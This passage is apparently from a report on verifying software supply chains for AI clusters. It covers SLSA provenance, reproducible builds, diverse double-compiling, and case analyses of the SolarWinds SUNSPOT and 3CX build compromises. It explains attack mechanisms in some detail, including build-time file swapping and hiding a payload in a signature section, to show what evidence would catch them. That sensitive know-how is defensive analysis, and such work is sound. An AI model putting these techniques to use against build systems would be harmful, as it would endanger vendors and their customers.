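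The malicious TanStack releases had valid provenance with the correct builder, repository, workflow and branch. Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, described this provenance as Build Level 3. SLSA (2026) replied that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, and that a Level 3 platform would have blocked the poisoned cache. SLSA has an interest in this conclusion, but its specification had prohibited shared caches of this kind before the attack. The disagreement also shows how easily people can overestimate a platform's level.

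A verifier who compared the TanStack records with the expected values would have found nothing wrong. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure, but that evidence was outside the provenance. SLSA argues that an alert on such runs would have detected the attack within minutes, but standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded. An attacker with full control of the build could presumably have let it finish normally.

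Provenance contained evidence of an attack on 1 June, but nobody acted on it. The attackers used a maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of more than 30 packages belonging to Red Hat, the enterprise Linux company. Red Hat required a review for changes to its main branch, so the attackers created temporary branches, put a false release workflow on each, and published from those. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) traced one malicious package to a branch that had existed for about a second.

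npm accepted the uploads because it checks a project's repository and the name of its workflow file, but not the branch. The provenance was valid and contained the name of the temporary branch. A verifier who accepted releases only from the main branch would have rejected every one of these packages, and SLSA already advises verifiers to check the branch. BoostSecurity published while still investigating. It inferred Red Hat's npm settings from what the attackers managed to do, and it had not confirmed how they got into the account. The branch name itself is in Sigstore's public log, where it remains even though npm has removed the packages.

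In August 2026 an attacker published ten malicious versions of openapi-react-query-codegen, a JavaScript package with 671,000 downloads a month, without stealing an account. According to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026), the package's release workflow responded to comments from any GitHub user. The attacker proposed a change from a personal copy of the project and commented "npm publish". The workflow then fetched the attacker's code, ran it and gave it the ability to publish. The malicious versions had valid provenance (Kennedy, *Mini Shai-Hulud worm hits openapi-react-query-codegen, spreads across npm, RubyGems, and PyPI*, 2026).

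GitHub runs comment-triggered workflows from a project's default branch, so the provenance probably listed the genuine repository and branch even though the code came from elsewhere. If so, checking the branch would have failed here, although it would have worked for Red Hat. A Level 3 platform might not have helped either, because Level 3 only ensures that a well-intentioned build runs securely and doesn't stop a project from writing a release process that builds a stranger's code.

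These cases show that valid provenance is weak evidence once someone has got into the release process. Provenance may still be useful, since the cases leave out any attacker it deterred or stopped. The cases were also unusually easy to investigate because the repositories, workflow runs and log entries were public. An outside reviewer would have much less evidence if the same thing happened inside a GPU vendor's private build platform.

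### How often anyone checks

A registry can count the packages that have provenance but not the customers who verify it, because a check on a private machine leaves no public trace. Incident reports give some indication. The attestations on the poisoned Ultralytics releases passed PyPI's verification. BoostSecurity says customers typically check whether a package has provenance from the expected repository, and the malicious Red Hat packages had it.

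The stronger checks are mostly optional. A project can restrict publishing to a protected branch by combining settings on GitHub and npm, but BoostSecurity says most projects never do. npm can now hold each release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. BoostSecurity expects few maintainers to turn this on.

According to SLSA, few large organizations could check every attestation for every dependency, because there are too many. SLSA therefore defines a verification summary, in which a trusted verifier examines the evidence once and signs a short statement of the result. A third party reviewing a lab's cluster could save a lot of work by relying on these summaries, but it would then depend on the verifier's competence and honesty.

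### Trusting the build platform

Signed build provenance lets a customer rely on the build platform and its operator instead of whoever uploaded the file. The customer still has to trust that the platform ran the build faithfully and recorded it accurately.

For open-source software, it is often better to trust the build platform than to trust each developer. Thousands of developers can upload packages to a public registry, but a few large platforms build many of those packages, and those platforms are easier to secure and examine than every developer's laptop. However, a platform that builds software for thousands of projects is also a worthwhile target for a state intelligence service.

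The shift can also be smaller than it appears. SLSA notes that developers on GitHub currently reach Build Level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own. It says "the trust root moves rather than disappears", since some of the opportunity to interfere passes from a project's own developers to whoever controls the shared workflow.

A GPU driver's vendor probably runs the build platform that signs the driver's provenance. A reviewer can then use the provenance to confirm that the file came through the vendor's official process, which rules out a swapped download and some mistakes or tampering by employees. But an intruder who controls the platform can still add code to the driver and sign a record with the correct repository, commit and parameters. The reviewer could detect this only with evidence from outside the platform, such as a second party's rebuild of the driver from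 the same source.

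## What does a reproducible build prove?

A rebuild lets outsiders check a build platform's output instead of trusting it. In the Orrin example, customers couldn't detect the altered kernel module because nobody had H(*f*), the hash of an honest build. If Orrin published the module's source code, outsiders could build the module on their own machines and compute H(*f*).

Comparing builds can reveal tampering only if the program is reproducible, meaning that two parties who start from the same source and follow the same build instructions get identical outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one build departed from that source or those instructions. If they match, either both builds were honest or something altered both in the same way.

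### Why two builds differ

Two builds of the same source usually differ, even when nobody has tampered with either, because a build reads more than source code. It may read the clock, the name of its folder or the number of processor cores, and traces of these often end up in the artifact. These traces rarely affect what the program does, but they change its hash.

| Cause | How it changes the artifact | Remedy |
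|---|---|---|
| Date and time | A tool writes the build time into the file | Set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a variable that gives every tool the same fixed date |
| Build folder | Debugging information contains the folder's full path | Have the compiler substitute a fixed path |
| File order | The disk lists files in arbitrary order and the archive keeps that order | Sort the list first |
| Language settings | Machines with different settings sort names differently | Use one standard setting for every build |
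| Parallel work | Steps finish in a different order, or the build adapts to the number of cores | Sort the results or fix the number of parallel steps |
| Random identifiers | A tool invents a new ID for each build | Compute the ID from the contents |
| Machine details | The build copies in the operating system version or other settings | Leave them out or fix their values |
| Signatures | Only the vendor has the private key | Keep the signature in a separate file, or remove it before comparing |

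Some signing methods use a random number, so even the vendor gets a different signature each time. Vendors can make signatures repeatable, but the May 2026 report from the Reproducible Builds project (2026) includes a warning from David A. Wheeler, a software-security researcher, that naive ways of doing so may reveal the private key.

Common causes explain only some of the failures. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) ran an automated search for four of them in 86,317 packages whose rebuilt files differed from the originals. Build dates appeared in 14.8% of the packages, environment variables and build IDs in 2.2% each, and details of the build machine's operating system in 1.3%. Together, the four causes accounted for 19.7% of the packages, and the search did not classify the rest.

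A mismatch therefore calls for investigation. Engineers usually start with diffoscope, a tool that unpacks two artifacts layer by layer and shows where they differ. The cause can be elsewhere in the build, such as a setting that one script exports and another program reads much later. Suozzo's 2026 talk *oss rebuild observability* described recording every program a build runs and every file it opens, then comparing the recordings from several runs.

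Rebuilders also need the same inputs, including the same compiler version. Suozzo called dependency lists "convenient fictions" and showed builds that fetched newer versions of a library than the list seemed to request. Debian, a large volunteer-run Linux distribution, records the build environment in a .buildinfo file during each original build so that others can recreate it.

### Rebuilding the file that users receive

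SLSA distinguishes "reproducible" from "verified reproducible". Orrin could show that its build is reproducible by running it twice on its own platform. It is verified reproducible only if two or more independent platforms have confirmed the result. If an intruder's implant added the same code every time, Orrin's own test would miss it, because both altered builds would match.

A vendor can run the separate platforms itself, as SolarWinds chose to do after its compromise, but a third party would then have to trust the vendor's account of the comparison. Outside rebuilders avoid this problem if they can get the source code.

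People who rebuild software to check it have to compare their result with the file that users download. Debian's older test system builds each package twice under different conditions and compares the results. This finds sources of variation but doesn't check the distributed file. A newer service, reproduce.debian.net, rebuilds the packages that Debian distributes. According to Reproducible Builds, this is the only way the technique can determine whether somebody has compromised the build systems.

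The older test system can also overstate how reproducible Debian's packages are. It had been building the GCC compiler without some of the optimizations used in Debian's real build. In May 2026 a developer turned them back on to avoid "a false sense of reproducibility".

To use the results, a customer needs signed hashes from several rebuilders and an installer that refuses files whose hashes don't match. Malka and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, with few exceptions, the infrastructure for this did not exist. Some of it has appeared since, including repro-threshold, which connects rebuild results to Debian's package installer and was announced on the Reproducible Builds mailing list as version 0.1.0.

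### Independent rebuilders

Suppose an attacker already controls Orrin's build platform, and a customer installs the driver only if three rebuilders all report the hash of the delivered file. The attacker must now control all three rebuilders as well. If each is compromised with probability 0.1 (an illustrative figure) and the compromises are independent, the check fails with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

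Now suppose all three use the same compiler package, which is compromised with probability 0.02. That single compromise defeats the whole check, so the probability of failure becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021.

The shared compiler makes failure about 21 times as likely. Adding rebuilders would hardly help, because even with ten the probability stays at about 0.02. Giving one of the three a different compiler would help more, if that compiler can produce the same output.

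If the customer requires all three rebuilders to agree, one broken or malicious rebuilder can block an urgent security update. Accepting two matches out of three avoids this, but the attacker then needs to compromise only two rebuilders. With independent compromises and no shared compiler, the probability of failure rises to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 28 times the original figure.

In practice, rebuilders have a lot in common. SLSA gives the example of rebuilders that all run the same pipeline software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it can compromise every one of them by sending a build request. The same program, rebuilderd, runs reproduce.debian.net and the equivalent services for Arch Linux and OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. A state attacker could also deliberately target all three rebuilders, or compel any that fall under its laws. Matching results from three rebuilders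 in different countries, with different software and administrators, would be much stronger evidence than matching results from ten run by one company.

### Debian's rule

In May 2026 Debian's *bits from the release team* announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian prepares its next stable release in a branch called testing. Since 9 May its software has blocked new packages from entering testing if reproduce.debian.net can't reproduce them, as well as updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. The release team may grant exceptions. According to Borisov's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, the rule doesn't affect the current stable release, and the first release prepared under it, Debian 14 or "forky", should arrive in mid-2027.

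When the rule took effect, reproduce.debian.net had reproduced 23,731 of forky's architecture-independent packages (98.29%) and failed to reproduce 414, according to It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*. These packages contain the same files for every type of processor, so they are mostly scripts, data and documentation. Compiled programs are a better comparison for a GPU driver. The older test system includes them, and in June 2026 Reproducible Builds listed 36,485 forky packages (95.4%) as reproducible on ordinary 64-bit PC processors and 1,256 (3.3%) as not reproducible. Most of the remaining packages failed to build.

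The share of Debian packages that are reproducible has risen a lot since the first mass rebuild in September 2013, when it was 24%, according to *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). The last few percent that aren't reproducible matter for security because an attacker can hide tampering in a package whose rebuilds never match anyway. As mismatches become rarer, each one is more suspicious and people have more time to investigate it.

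A result can also go out of date. Arch Linux's service listed the text-search program grep as reproducible, but a user's later rebuild did not match. The build downloads translations from the internet, and these had since changed.

According to *Debian to require reproducible builds*, Gioele Barabucci pointed out that Debian's definition of reproducible covers only builds inside an instance of Debian's own build environment. A rebuilder who follows the .buildinfo file installs Debian's compiler, so a compromised compiler package could affect the original build and every rebuild.

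### NixOS, containers and old software

The largest test of reproducible builds used Nix, a package manager that builds each package from its declared inputs and hides everything else on the machine from the build. Malka and colleagues rebuilt packages from 17 snapshots of the Nix package collection, taken between July 2017 and April 2023. They ran 709,816 builds and compared the results with the files the project's servers had originally produced. More than 99% of the packages still built. Excluding one bad snapshot, between 69% and 91% were bit-for-bit identical to the originals, and the rate rose over time.

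Reproducibility can be fragile. In the bad snapshot, from June 2020, the share of reproducible Python packages fell by almost 90 percentage points to 6.01% because an update to the installer pip had changed how it compiled files. The share had recovered to 98.28% by April 2023. For Haskell packages, it stayed at around 60% despite improvements elsewhere. Most repairs seem to have been accidental, since the researchers found no mention of reproducibility in 93 of 100 repairs sampled at random.

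The study is good evidence that reproducible builds are practical for a large collection of open-source software. It is weaker evidence that the software was untampered, because the researchers downloaded each package's source and dependencies, including its compiler, from the project's official store. If an attacker had planted a malicious compiler there, the rebuilt files would still have matched.

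Results are much worse for containers, which AI clusters use heavily. A study by Oreofe Solarin, summarized in the February 2026 report of Reproducible Builds (2026), examined 2,000 GitHub repositories with instructions for building a container. Only 56% produced a container, and 2.7% of those were identical when rebuilt. Changes to the build setup helped, but 78.7% remained unreproducible.

Software also becomes harder to reproduce as it ages. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a test of 18,904 Android app versions that the F-Droid app store had once confirmed as reproducible. Researchers could rebuild only 83% of them, and most of the failures were due to missing dependencies. Of the rebuilt versions, 94% still matched. A reviewer who may need to check a driver years later should therefore keep the compiler and every dependency as well as the source code.

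### Google's OSS Rebuild

Debian and Nix build their own packages and can impose rules on the process, but public registries such as PyPI mostly accept whatever a developer uploads. Google started OSS Rebuild to check such packages without asking developers to change anything. *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025) announced support for Python, JavaScript and Rust packages. By early 2026 the project also covered Ruby and Debian packages.

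The system works out which source revision a package came from and how to build it, then builds it in Google's environment. It removes differences it considers harmless, such as timestamps and compression settings, and compares the result with the published package. If they match, Google signs provenance that meets SLSA Build Level 3 and publishes the build instructions so others can repeat the build. Even a package built on a developer's laptop can get evidence from an independent platform this way.

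Dietrich, White and colleagues (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, tried to rebuild popular PyPI releases with OSS Rebuild's software. They excluded 1,731 of 12,180 releases because these contained compiled parts, which the tool doesn't build. The tool produced a package for 56.5% of the remaining 10,449. Only 19.1% of these rebuilds were byte-for-byte identical to the published packages.

Many failures happened before the build began. The tool could not identify the source commit for 958 releases, about a fifth of all failures. Good provenance would help because it records the commit, and the rebuild would then test whether the provenance is true.

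Because few rebuilds match the published package exactly, some researchers disagree about whether a looser comparison is acceptable. Dietrich and colleagues wrote a tool with explicit rules about which differences are harmless. When the rebuild and the published package came from the same source, the tool classified 78.9% of rebuilds as equivalent. Malka and colleagues argue that a looser comparison may not be necessary, since exact matches are achievable at scale.

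Both positions are reasonable for the software they concern. Nix controls its build environment and PyPI doesn't, so insisting on exact matches would leave most PyPI packages with no evidence. But checking an exact match only requires comparing two hashes, while accepting a looser match requires the reviewer to trust the rules about which differences to ignore. An attacker could hide code in a difference that the rules wrongly ignore. Against a state intelligence service, an exact match is clearly preferable where one is available.

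### A compiler that hides its own tampering

A shared compiler is dangerous even if everyone can read its source code. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the problem in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system, and Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made it famous in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, recounts how Thompson's attack works:

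1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, when it compiles the login program, it adds a backdoor.
2. The attacker adds a second change. When the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source once to get a malicious compiler, then restores the original source code.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean. But the malicious compiler still inserts the backdoor whenever it compiles the login program, and it produces another malicious compiler whenever it compiles the compiler's source.

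Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed. He had also altered their disassembler, a tool for inspecting machine code, to conceal the change. In a related attack in 2015, XcodeGhost, a doctored copy of Apple's development tools, added malicious code to about 4,000 apps.

Rebuilding doesn't expose Thompson's attack if everyone uses the malicious compiler. Three honest rebuilders could compile Orrin's clean source, get the same backdoored driver and report a match. Rebuilding the compiler from its source with the malicious compiler doesn't help either, because the malicious compiler would insert the same attack into the new one.

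### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's reply, based on an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998, is to bring in a second compiler. Let *A* be the suspect compiler's binary, *s* the source code it supposedly came from, and *T* a different compiler. Write c(*s*, *X*) for the binary that compiler *X* produces from *s*. The reviewer first confirms that c(*s*, *A*) = *A*, so the compiler can reproduce itself. A malicious compiler passes this test, but an honest one has to pass it too or the final comparison won't work. The reviewer then compiles *s* twice:

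1. *B*₁ = c(*s*, *T*)
2. *B*₂ = c(*s*, *B*₁)

If *B*₂ is bit-for-bit identical to *A*, the source code accurately represents the suspect binary.

*B*₁'s binary code will differ from *A*'s because *T* translates source code in its own way. But if *T* is untampered, *B*₁ does what *s* specifies, just as an untampered *A* would. Programs that do the same thing should give the same output for the same input, so *B*₁ should compile *s* into the same binary that an untampered *A* would, which is *A* itself. If *A* contains a backdoor that isn't in *s*, *B*₁ won't add it, so its output, *B*₂, will differ from *A*.

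This argument assumes that the compiler is deterministic and that *T* can compile the compiler's source code correctly. It also assumes that the operating system, libraries and other tools used for the test do not reinsert the backdoor, and that the reviewer has a trustworthy machine for the final comparison. Wheeler notes that an attacker could plant the trigger in any of these instead of in the compiler.

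*T* can be slow or even malicious, as long as its malice doesn't affect this particular result. To defeat the test, an attacker would need *T* to recognize the source of *A* and insert the same backdoor that *A* contains. That is difficult if the two compilers have different authors and histories. A reviewer can also repeat the test with several choices of *T*. Recent work makes unusual choices possible, such as Laurent Huberdeau's pnut, a C compiler that people can build from readable source code with any standard Unix shell.

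Diverse double-compiling suits third-party reviewers well because they can do it after the vendor has released the compiler, without changing how the vendor builds or ships it, and several reviewers can repeat the technique independently. However, reviewers need the compiler's source code, so outsiders can't use the technique on a closed-source compiler. It also has to be repeated for each new compiler binary.

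### What a match leaves open

A match between independent rebuilds shows that the artifact corresponds to a particular source revision and set of dependencies. According to SLSA, reproducible builds do not address threats to the source, the dependencies or distribution.

If the source is malicious, every honest rebuilder will reproduce the malicious program, as happened with the backdoored xz-utils package. For open-source software, a match at least shows that the program was built from the source that reviewers can read, though they still have to find the malicious part.

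Dependencies cause a similar problem. Suppose an attacker poisons metricpack 3.1.4 on PyPI before Orrin downloads it. The rebuilders follow Orrin's instructions, fetch the same file and get the same driver. To detect this, they would have to rebuild Metricpack from its own source, then its dependencies, and so on. Even that would fail if the attacker had changed Metricpack's source.

A match also applies only to the file that the rebuilders checked. Orrin's public driver could match while an attacker sends an altered one to a single lab. The lab can detect this by hashing the file it received and comparing the result with the rebuilders' hashes, which is an improvement over relying on the vendor's signature. But distributors can interfere with this comparison. In October 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app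 Signal.

A more careful attacker might send the lab an altered driver and give the rebuilders source code with the same alteration, so that their build matches the driver. To expose this, the rebuilders would have to record what they build in a transparency log that somebody monitors.

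## Would this evidence have exposed the SolarWinds and 3CX compromises?

SolarWinds and 3CX both shipped malicious code to customers in official releases of closed-source products. In each case, a group that investigators linked to a state had broken into the vendor's build machines, and such a group might tamper with a GPU driver the same way. In *Batten Down Your Packages*, a review by Google's security teams of recent attacks, Vanderlee and Carrera (2026) counted only a handful of this kind in 2025 and early 2026, while attacks on open-source packages grew quickly. But the SolarWinds and 3CX incident reports are detailed enough to work out what an SBOM, a provenance record or a rebuild would have contained.

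### How SUNSPOT altered SolarWinds' builds

SolarWinds sells Orion, which organizations use to monitor and manage their networks. The intruders used two pieces of malware with similar names. SUNBURST was the backdoor that reached customers, and SUNSPOT was the tool on a SolarWinds build server that put SUNBURST into Orion. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, explains how the tool worked:

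1. A scheduled task started SUNSPOT whenever the build server booted. SUNSPOT then looked every second for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft tool that compiled Orion.
2. When it found MsBuild.exe, it read the tool's command line from memory to see whether the build was for Orion.
3. It hashed a source file called InventoryManager.cs and continued only if the hash matched the version its makers had prepared for.
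4. It backed up the file and put a version containing SUNBURST in its place. The compiler then read that version.
5. When MsBuild.exe finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the backup.

SUNSPOT changed the file only in the build server's working copy, so the repository stayed clean. Anyone who opened the file before or after a build would have seen the genuine code.

The intruders took care to avoid build errors, which would have made SolarWinds' developers investigate. They used the hash check in step 3, turned off compiler warnings around their own code, and gave SUNSPOT a way to finish any replacement in progress before it quit.

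SolarWinds then signed the altered product as usual. The Hacker News (2021) reported preliminary evidence that the intruders had also compromised the company's code-signing infrastructure, but SUNSPOT didn't require this, because the backdoor was already in the product before signing.

The operation took well over a year. SolarWinds found that the intruders had been in its development environment and other systems for at least nine months before October 2019. According to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, that month's Orion release appears to contain changes that tested whether they could insert code. SUNSPOT probably dates from 20 February 2020, and SolarWinds released builds containing SUNBURST between March and June, when the intruders removed their malware from the build environment.

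Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions. SolarWinds later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 of them, and said this agreed with US government estimates. Many of the others either never installed the update or ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact its operators.

Nobody discovered the attack by examining Orion's build. SolarWinds had investigated one customer's report of suspicious activity with that customer and two security companies, but they did not find the backdoor. Another security company, FireEye, then discovered a breach of its own network and traced it to Orion, according to NetSec.news' *Third Malware Variant was Used by SolarWinds Hackers*. FireEye notified SolarWinds on 12 December 2020, according to iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*.

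### From a trading program to 3CX's phone app

3CX makes software for phone calls over the internet. More than 600,000 companies use its phone system, according to *Red flags flew over software supply chain-compromised 3CX update*, an analysis by the security vendor ReversingLabs. After the attack, 3CX hired Mandiant, an incident-response company owned by Google, to find out how the intruders got in.

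Mandiant traced the attack to a different company's product. Trading Technologies had retired its X_TRADER program for financial traders in 2020, but the installer was still on its website in 2022. According to 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*, a 3CX employee installed X_TRADER on a personal computer. The installer contained malware, although it came from the official website and had a valid Trading Technologies signature. The malware gave the intruders full control of the computer, and Mandiant believes they used it to steal the employee's 3CX password. Two days later they logged in to 3CX's network with the employee's credentials. They collected more passwords while moving through the network, and eventually took over the Windows and macOS build environments.

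Mandiant called the 3CX compromise the first case it had seen of one software supply-chain attack leading to another, in a report that KrebsOnSecurity (2023) quoted. It attributed the intrusion to a group with links to North Korea. Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reports that Trading Technologies had not yet verified Mandiant's account when it responded, and that it objected to the term "supply-chain attack" because it had never supplied 3CX.

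3CX built its desktop app on Electron, an open-source framework. In the Windows version, the attackers altered two libraries that come with Electron. They hid an encrypted payload in d3dcompiler_47.dll, a Microsoft graphics library, and added code to ffmpeg.dll, an audio and video library, to extract and run it. Sophos (2023) found that ffmpeg.dll still worked normally, so the app behaved as users expected. The malware also waited between one and four weeks before downloading its next stage.

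The altered Microsoft library still passed Windows' signature check. Windows programs carry their signature inside the file, and a signature cannot cover itself, so Windows leaves the signature section out when it computes the hash. The attackers appended their hidden payload to that section, so the hash did not change and Windows reported a valid Microsoft signature. Microsoft had disclosed this weakness in December 2013 but never made the fix mandatory, according to SC Media's *3CX breach highlights Windows flaw with non mandatory fix*.

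Some copies of the malicious ffmpeg.dll had a valid 3CX signature. ReversingLabs thinks 3CX's build process probably signed whatever components it fetched, in which case the attackers didn't have to steal a key.

Customers began reporting on 22 March 2023 that their security software was flagging the 3CX app. Many wondered whether the alerts were false alarms. Security companies confirmed the attack on 29 March, and 3CX acknowledged it the next day.

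### Testing the evidence

The table shows what each kind of evidence would probably have revealed if both companies had produced it with working tools. These are inferences from how the attacks worked, not the results of an experiment.

| Case | Evidence | What it would have shown | To whom | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | SBOM with component hashes | Nothing wrong | Nobody | No public copy of the altered library existed to compare with |
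| SolarWinds | Level 2 provenance | A valid record with the clean source commit | Nobody | The record would have been accurate, so checking it would not have helped |
| SolarWinds | Level 3 provenance | The same, if the attack still succeeded | Nobody | Isolated builds might have removed SUNSPOT |
| SolarWinds | Independent rebuild | Extra code in one library | Anyone with the source code | A clean build platform, and a reproducible build or a close comparison |
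| 3CX | SBOM with component hashes | Two libraries that differ from the public versions | Any customer or outside reviewer | Hashes of the delivered files, and somebody who compares them |
| 3CX | Level 2 provenance | A valid record, perhaps with a suspicious library hash | Anyone with the record | A complete list of dependencies |
| 3CX | Level 3 provenance | The same, if the attack still succeeded | Anyone with the record | As for Level 2, though isolation might have removed the intruders' malware |
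| 3CX | Independent rebuild | Two libraries that differ | Anyone, for the Electron files | Electron files from the official project |

### Component hashes

The SUNBURST code was inside one of SolarWinds' own Orion files, not in an added component. As with Orrin's kernel module, an SBOM of the finished product would have listed the altered library under its usual name, with a hash that matched it.

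Comparing customers' copies with each other would not have revealed the tampering either, because the intruders sent everyone the same release and chose their victims afterwards. Earlier releases were not a safe reference, because those from October 2019 onward might have contained the intruders' test code.

This evidence would have worked much better for 3CX because the attackers changed files that other people publish. ReversingLabs matched most of the app's libraries to Electron version 19.1.9. A reviewer could have downloaded that version, hashed its copies of ffmpeg.dll and d3dcompiler_47.dll, and found that 3CX's copies were different. After the alarm was raised, Sophos compared 3CX's ffmpeg.dll with the same file in other Electron apps and found the malicious code only in 3CX's copy.

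Signatures complicate this comparison because an untampered copy of ffmpeg.dll will have a different hash from Electron's if the vendor adds its own signature. The usual remedy is to remove signatures before comparing, but removing the signature section from d3dcompiler_47.dll would also have removed the payload, leaving a file that matched Microsoft's. The reviewer would still have caught the change to ffmpeg.dll, because it was in the code. A reviewer should therefore compare whole files wherever possible and examine anything unusual in the signature section.

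An SBOM would have helped mainly by listing which version of Electron to download for comparison. The reviewer would still have had to compare the files, and could have done without the SBOM by unpacking the app. The compilation timestamps were also a clue. Most of the libraries had the same timestamp on 30 November 2022, but the one in ffmpeg.dll was from 12 November. An attacker can easily change a timestamp, so matching timestamps would have meant little.

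Component hashes would therefore have exposed the 3CX compromise only because the attackers chose to tamper with a public component. If they had put the same code in one of 3CX's own program files, the SBOM would have been as useless as in the SolarWinds case. Attackers who expect reviewers to compare public components will presumably avoid tampering with them.

No SBOM for the phone app would have listed X_TRADER, because it was on an employee's personal computer and was never part of 3CX's product. A reviewer can check every supplier in a vendor's records and still miss the software that intruders use to get in.

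### SLSA's claim about SolarWinds

SLSA lists SolarWinds among the attacks it could have prevented. According to SLSA, higher build levels make it "more difficult for an attacker to forge the SLSA provenance and gain persistence". The SolarWinds intruders would have had no reason to forge provenance, but they did depend on persistence, with malware that stayed on the build server from one build to the next.

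If SolarWinds' build platform had issued signed provenance for a backdoored Orion release, the record would have contained accurate information: the hash of the release that customers received, the identity of the build platform and the source commit that the platform fetched. A customer would naturally have concluded that the release was compiled from that commit's unmodified source. That would have been false, because SUNSPOT replaced a file between the fetch and the compilation.

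For this reason, Level 2 provenance would have passed every check. Hashing the source files again after the build wouldn't have helped, since SUNSPOT had already restored the original. The platform would have had to hash the file as the compiler read it. Even then, SUNSPOT's makers might have found a way to interfere with the hashing, because the malware ran on the same machine with enough privileges to read other programs' memory.

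SLSA's point about persistence is stronger. SUNSPOT relied on a scheduled task that survived every restart of the build server. SLSA Level 3 requires that one build leave nothing behind that could affect the next, and platforms often meet this requirement by running each build on a temporary machine. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend such machines partly because intruders can't keep a lasting presence on them. SUNSPOT would have disappeared from a temporary machine after one build unless the intruders had also altered the template for new machines or the system that starts them.

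The attackers might well have managed that. They had been in SolarWinds' systems for at least nine months before the test run, and CrowdStrike concluded that they understood Orion's build process before they wrote SUNSPOT. SolarWinds never established how the attackers first got in. It narrowed the possibilities to an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing or a trick such as a phishing email, so it is hard to say which defenses would have stopped them.

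SLSA's claim is therefore reasonable as a claim about prevention, because Level 3 would have made the attack harder and perhaps stopped it. But if the attack had still succeeded, a third party would have seen a valid Level 3 record and had no reason to suspect anything.

Provenance might have been more useful at 3CX, depending on when the attackers swapped the libraries. ReversingLabs estimated that they had compromised the store from which 3CX's build fetched its Electron files. It did so before Mandiant reported that the intruders controlled the build environments, and could not say whether the store was inside 3CX. If ReversingLabs was right, a complete list of resolved dependencies would have included the hash of the malicious ffmpeg.dll, and a reviewer could have compared that hash with the public version's. If the attackers swapped the file later in the build, the list would have contained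 the genuine hash, and the file in the finished app would not have matched it. But the list might have been incomplete, and intruders who control the build platform could falsify it.

### Rebuilding Orion and the 3CX app

An independent rebuild is the only evidence in the table that would have exposed the SolarWinds attack. The source code in the repository was clean, and SUNSPOT was on SolarWinds' build server. Anyone who compiled that source on an uncompromised machine would have got a library without SUNBURST.

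Routine rebuilds could also have given an early warning. Rebuilding the October 2019 release would have revealed the intruders' test code about five months before the first release containing SUNBURST and 14 months before FireEye's call. This assumes someone rebuilt every release and investigated every mismatch.

Orion may not have needed to be perfectly reproducible for this to work. The affected library was written in C#, and analysts can convert compiled C# back into fairly readable code. CrowdStrike printed SUNBURST's source next to code recovered from a backdoored Orion library, and the two are nearly identical. A reviewer could probably have spotted the added code among harmless differences such as dates. A GPU driver compiled from C or C++ is much harder to read, so an exact match matters more there.

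The main obstacle was that Orion's source was private, so an outsider could have rebuilt the software only with SolarWinds' permission. SolarWinds did give security professionals the code libraries that it believed SUNBURST had affected, but only after the attack. This shows that a closed-source vendor can share code with outsiders when it has a strong enough reason.

A reviewer could have caught the 3CX attack without 3CX's private code by checking only the altered libraries, which were open-source or publicly available. But the reviewer would have had to get the Electron files from the official project. If 3CX's build instructions pointed to a compromised store, a rebuilder who followed them would have fetched the same malicious libraries and reported a match.

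### Attacks with fewer victims

SolarWinds and 3CX both sent the malicious release to many customers, some of whom had good enough security to notice. An attack on a frontier lab might reach only that lab, leaving no other customer to detect it as FireEye did with SolarWinds.

Recent attacks on vendors have tended to be narrow. Vanderlee and Carrera describe most of the 2025 and early 2026 cases as espionage with deliberately few targets. In one case, attackers altered installers for DAEMON Tools, a disk-image program, to collect information about each computer, then sent more capable malware only to selected victims. In another, North Korean attackers compromised a developer's computer at a cryptocurrency company and tailored their code to a single customer, from which they stole about $1.4 billion.

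Component hashes and provenance are more useful against attacks that replace software after it is built than they would have been against SolarWinds. Between June and December 2025, attackers controlled hosting infrastructure that delivered updates for Notepad++, a text editor. If they left the build alone, any malicious update they served would have had a different hash from the genuine one and would not have matched provenance from the real build platform. The same applies to a driver swapped on its way to a lab. If an intruder in the vendor's build platform made a special build for one lab, neither kind of evidence would expose it unless the lab also compared hashes with other customers or checked a transparency log.

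### SolarWinds' later build system

About five months after the discovery, SolarWinds announced that it now ran its builds in three separate environments, each with its own user credentials, and compared the results. An intruder would have to carry out the same attack in all three to avoid a mismatch. SolarWinds also said that it kept changing its build systems, so that an implant written for one would be less likely to work in another.

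This design works well against the original attack. SUNSPOT was written for one particular build process, and the same implant on one of three servers would have produced a build that didn't match the other two. The design does not protect against a malicious change in the source repository, because all three servers would compile it.

The 3CX case suggests that separate build environments are not enough if one company runs them all. The intruders took over two build environments with different operating systems, using passwords they collected during the intrusion. SolarWinds says that no account has privileges in more than one of its environments. That is the right precaution, but an outsider cannot confirm it from the finished product.

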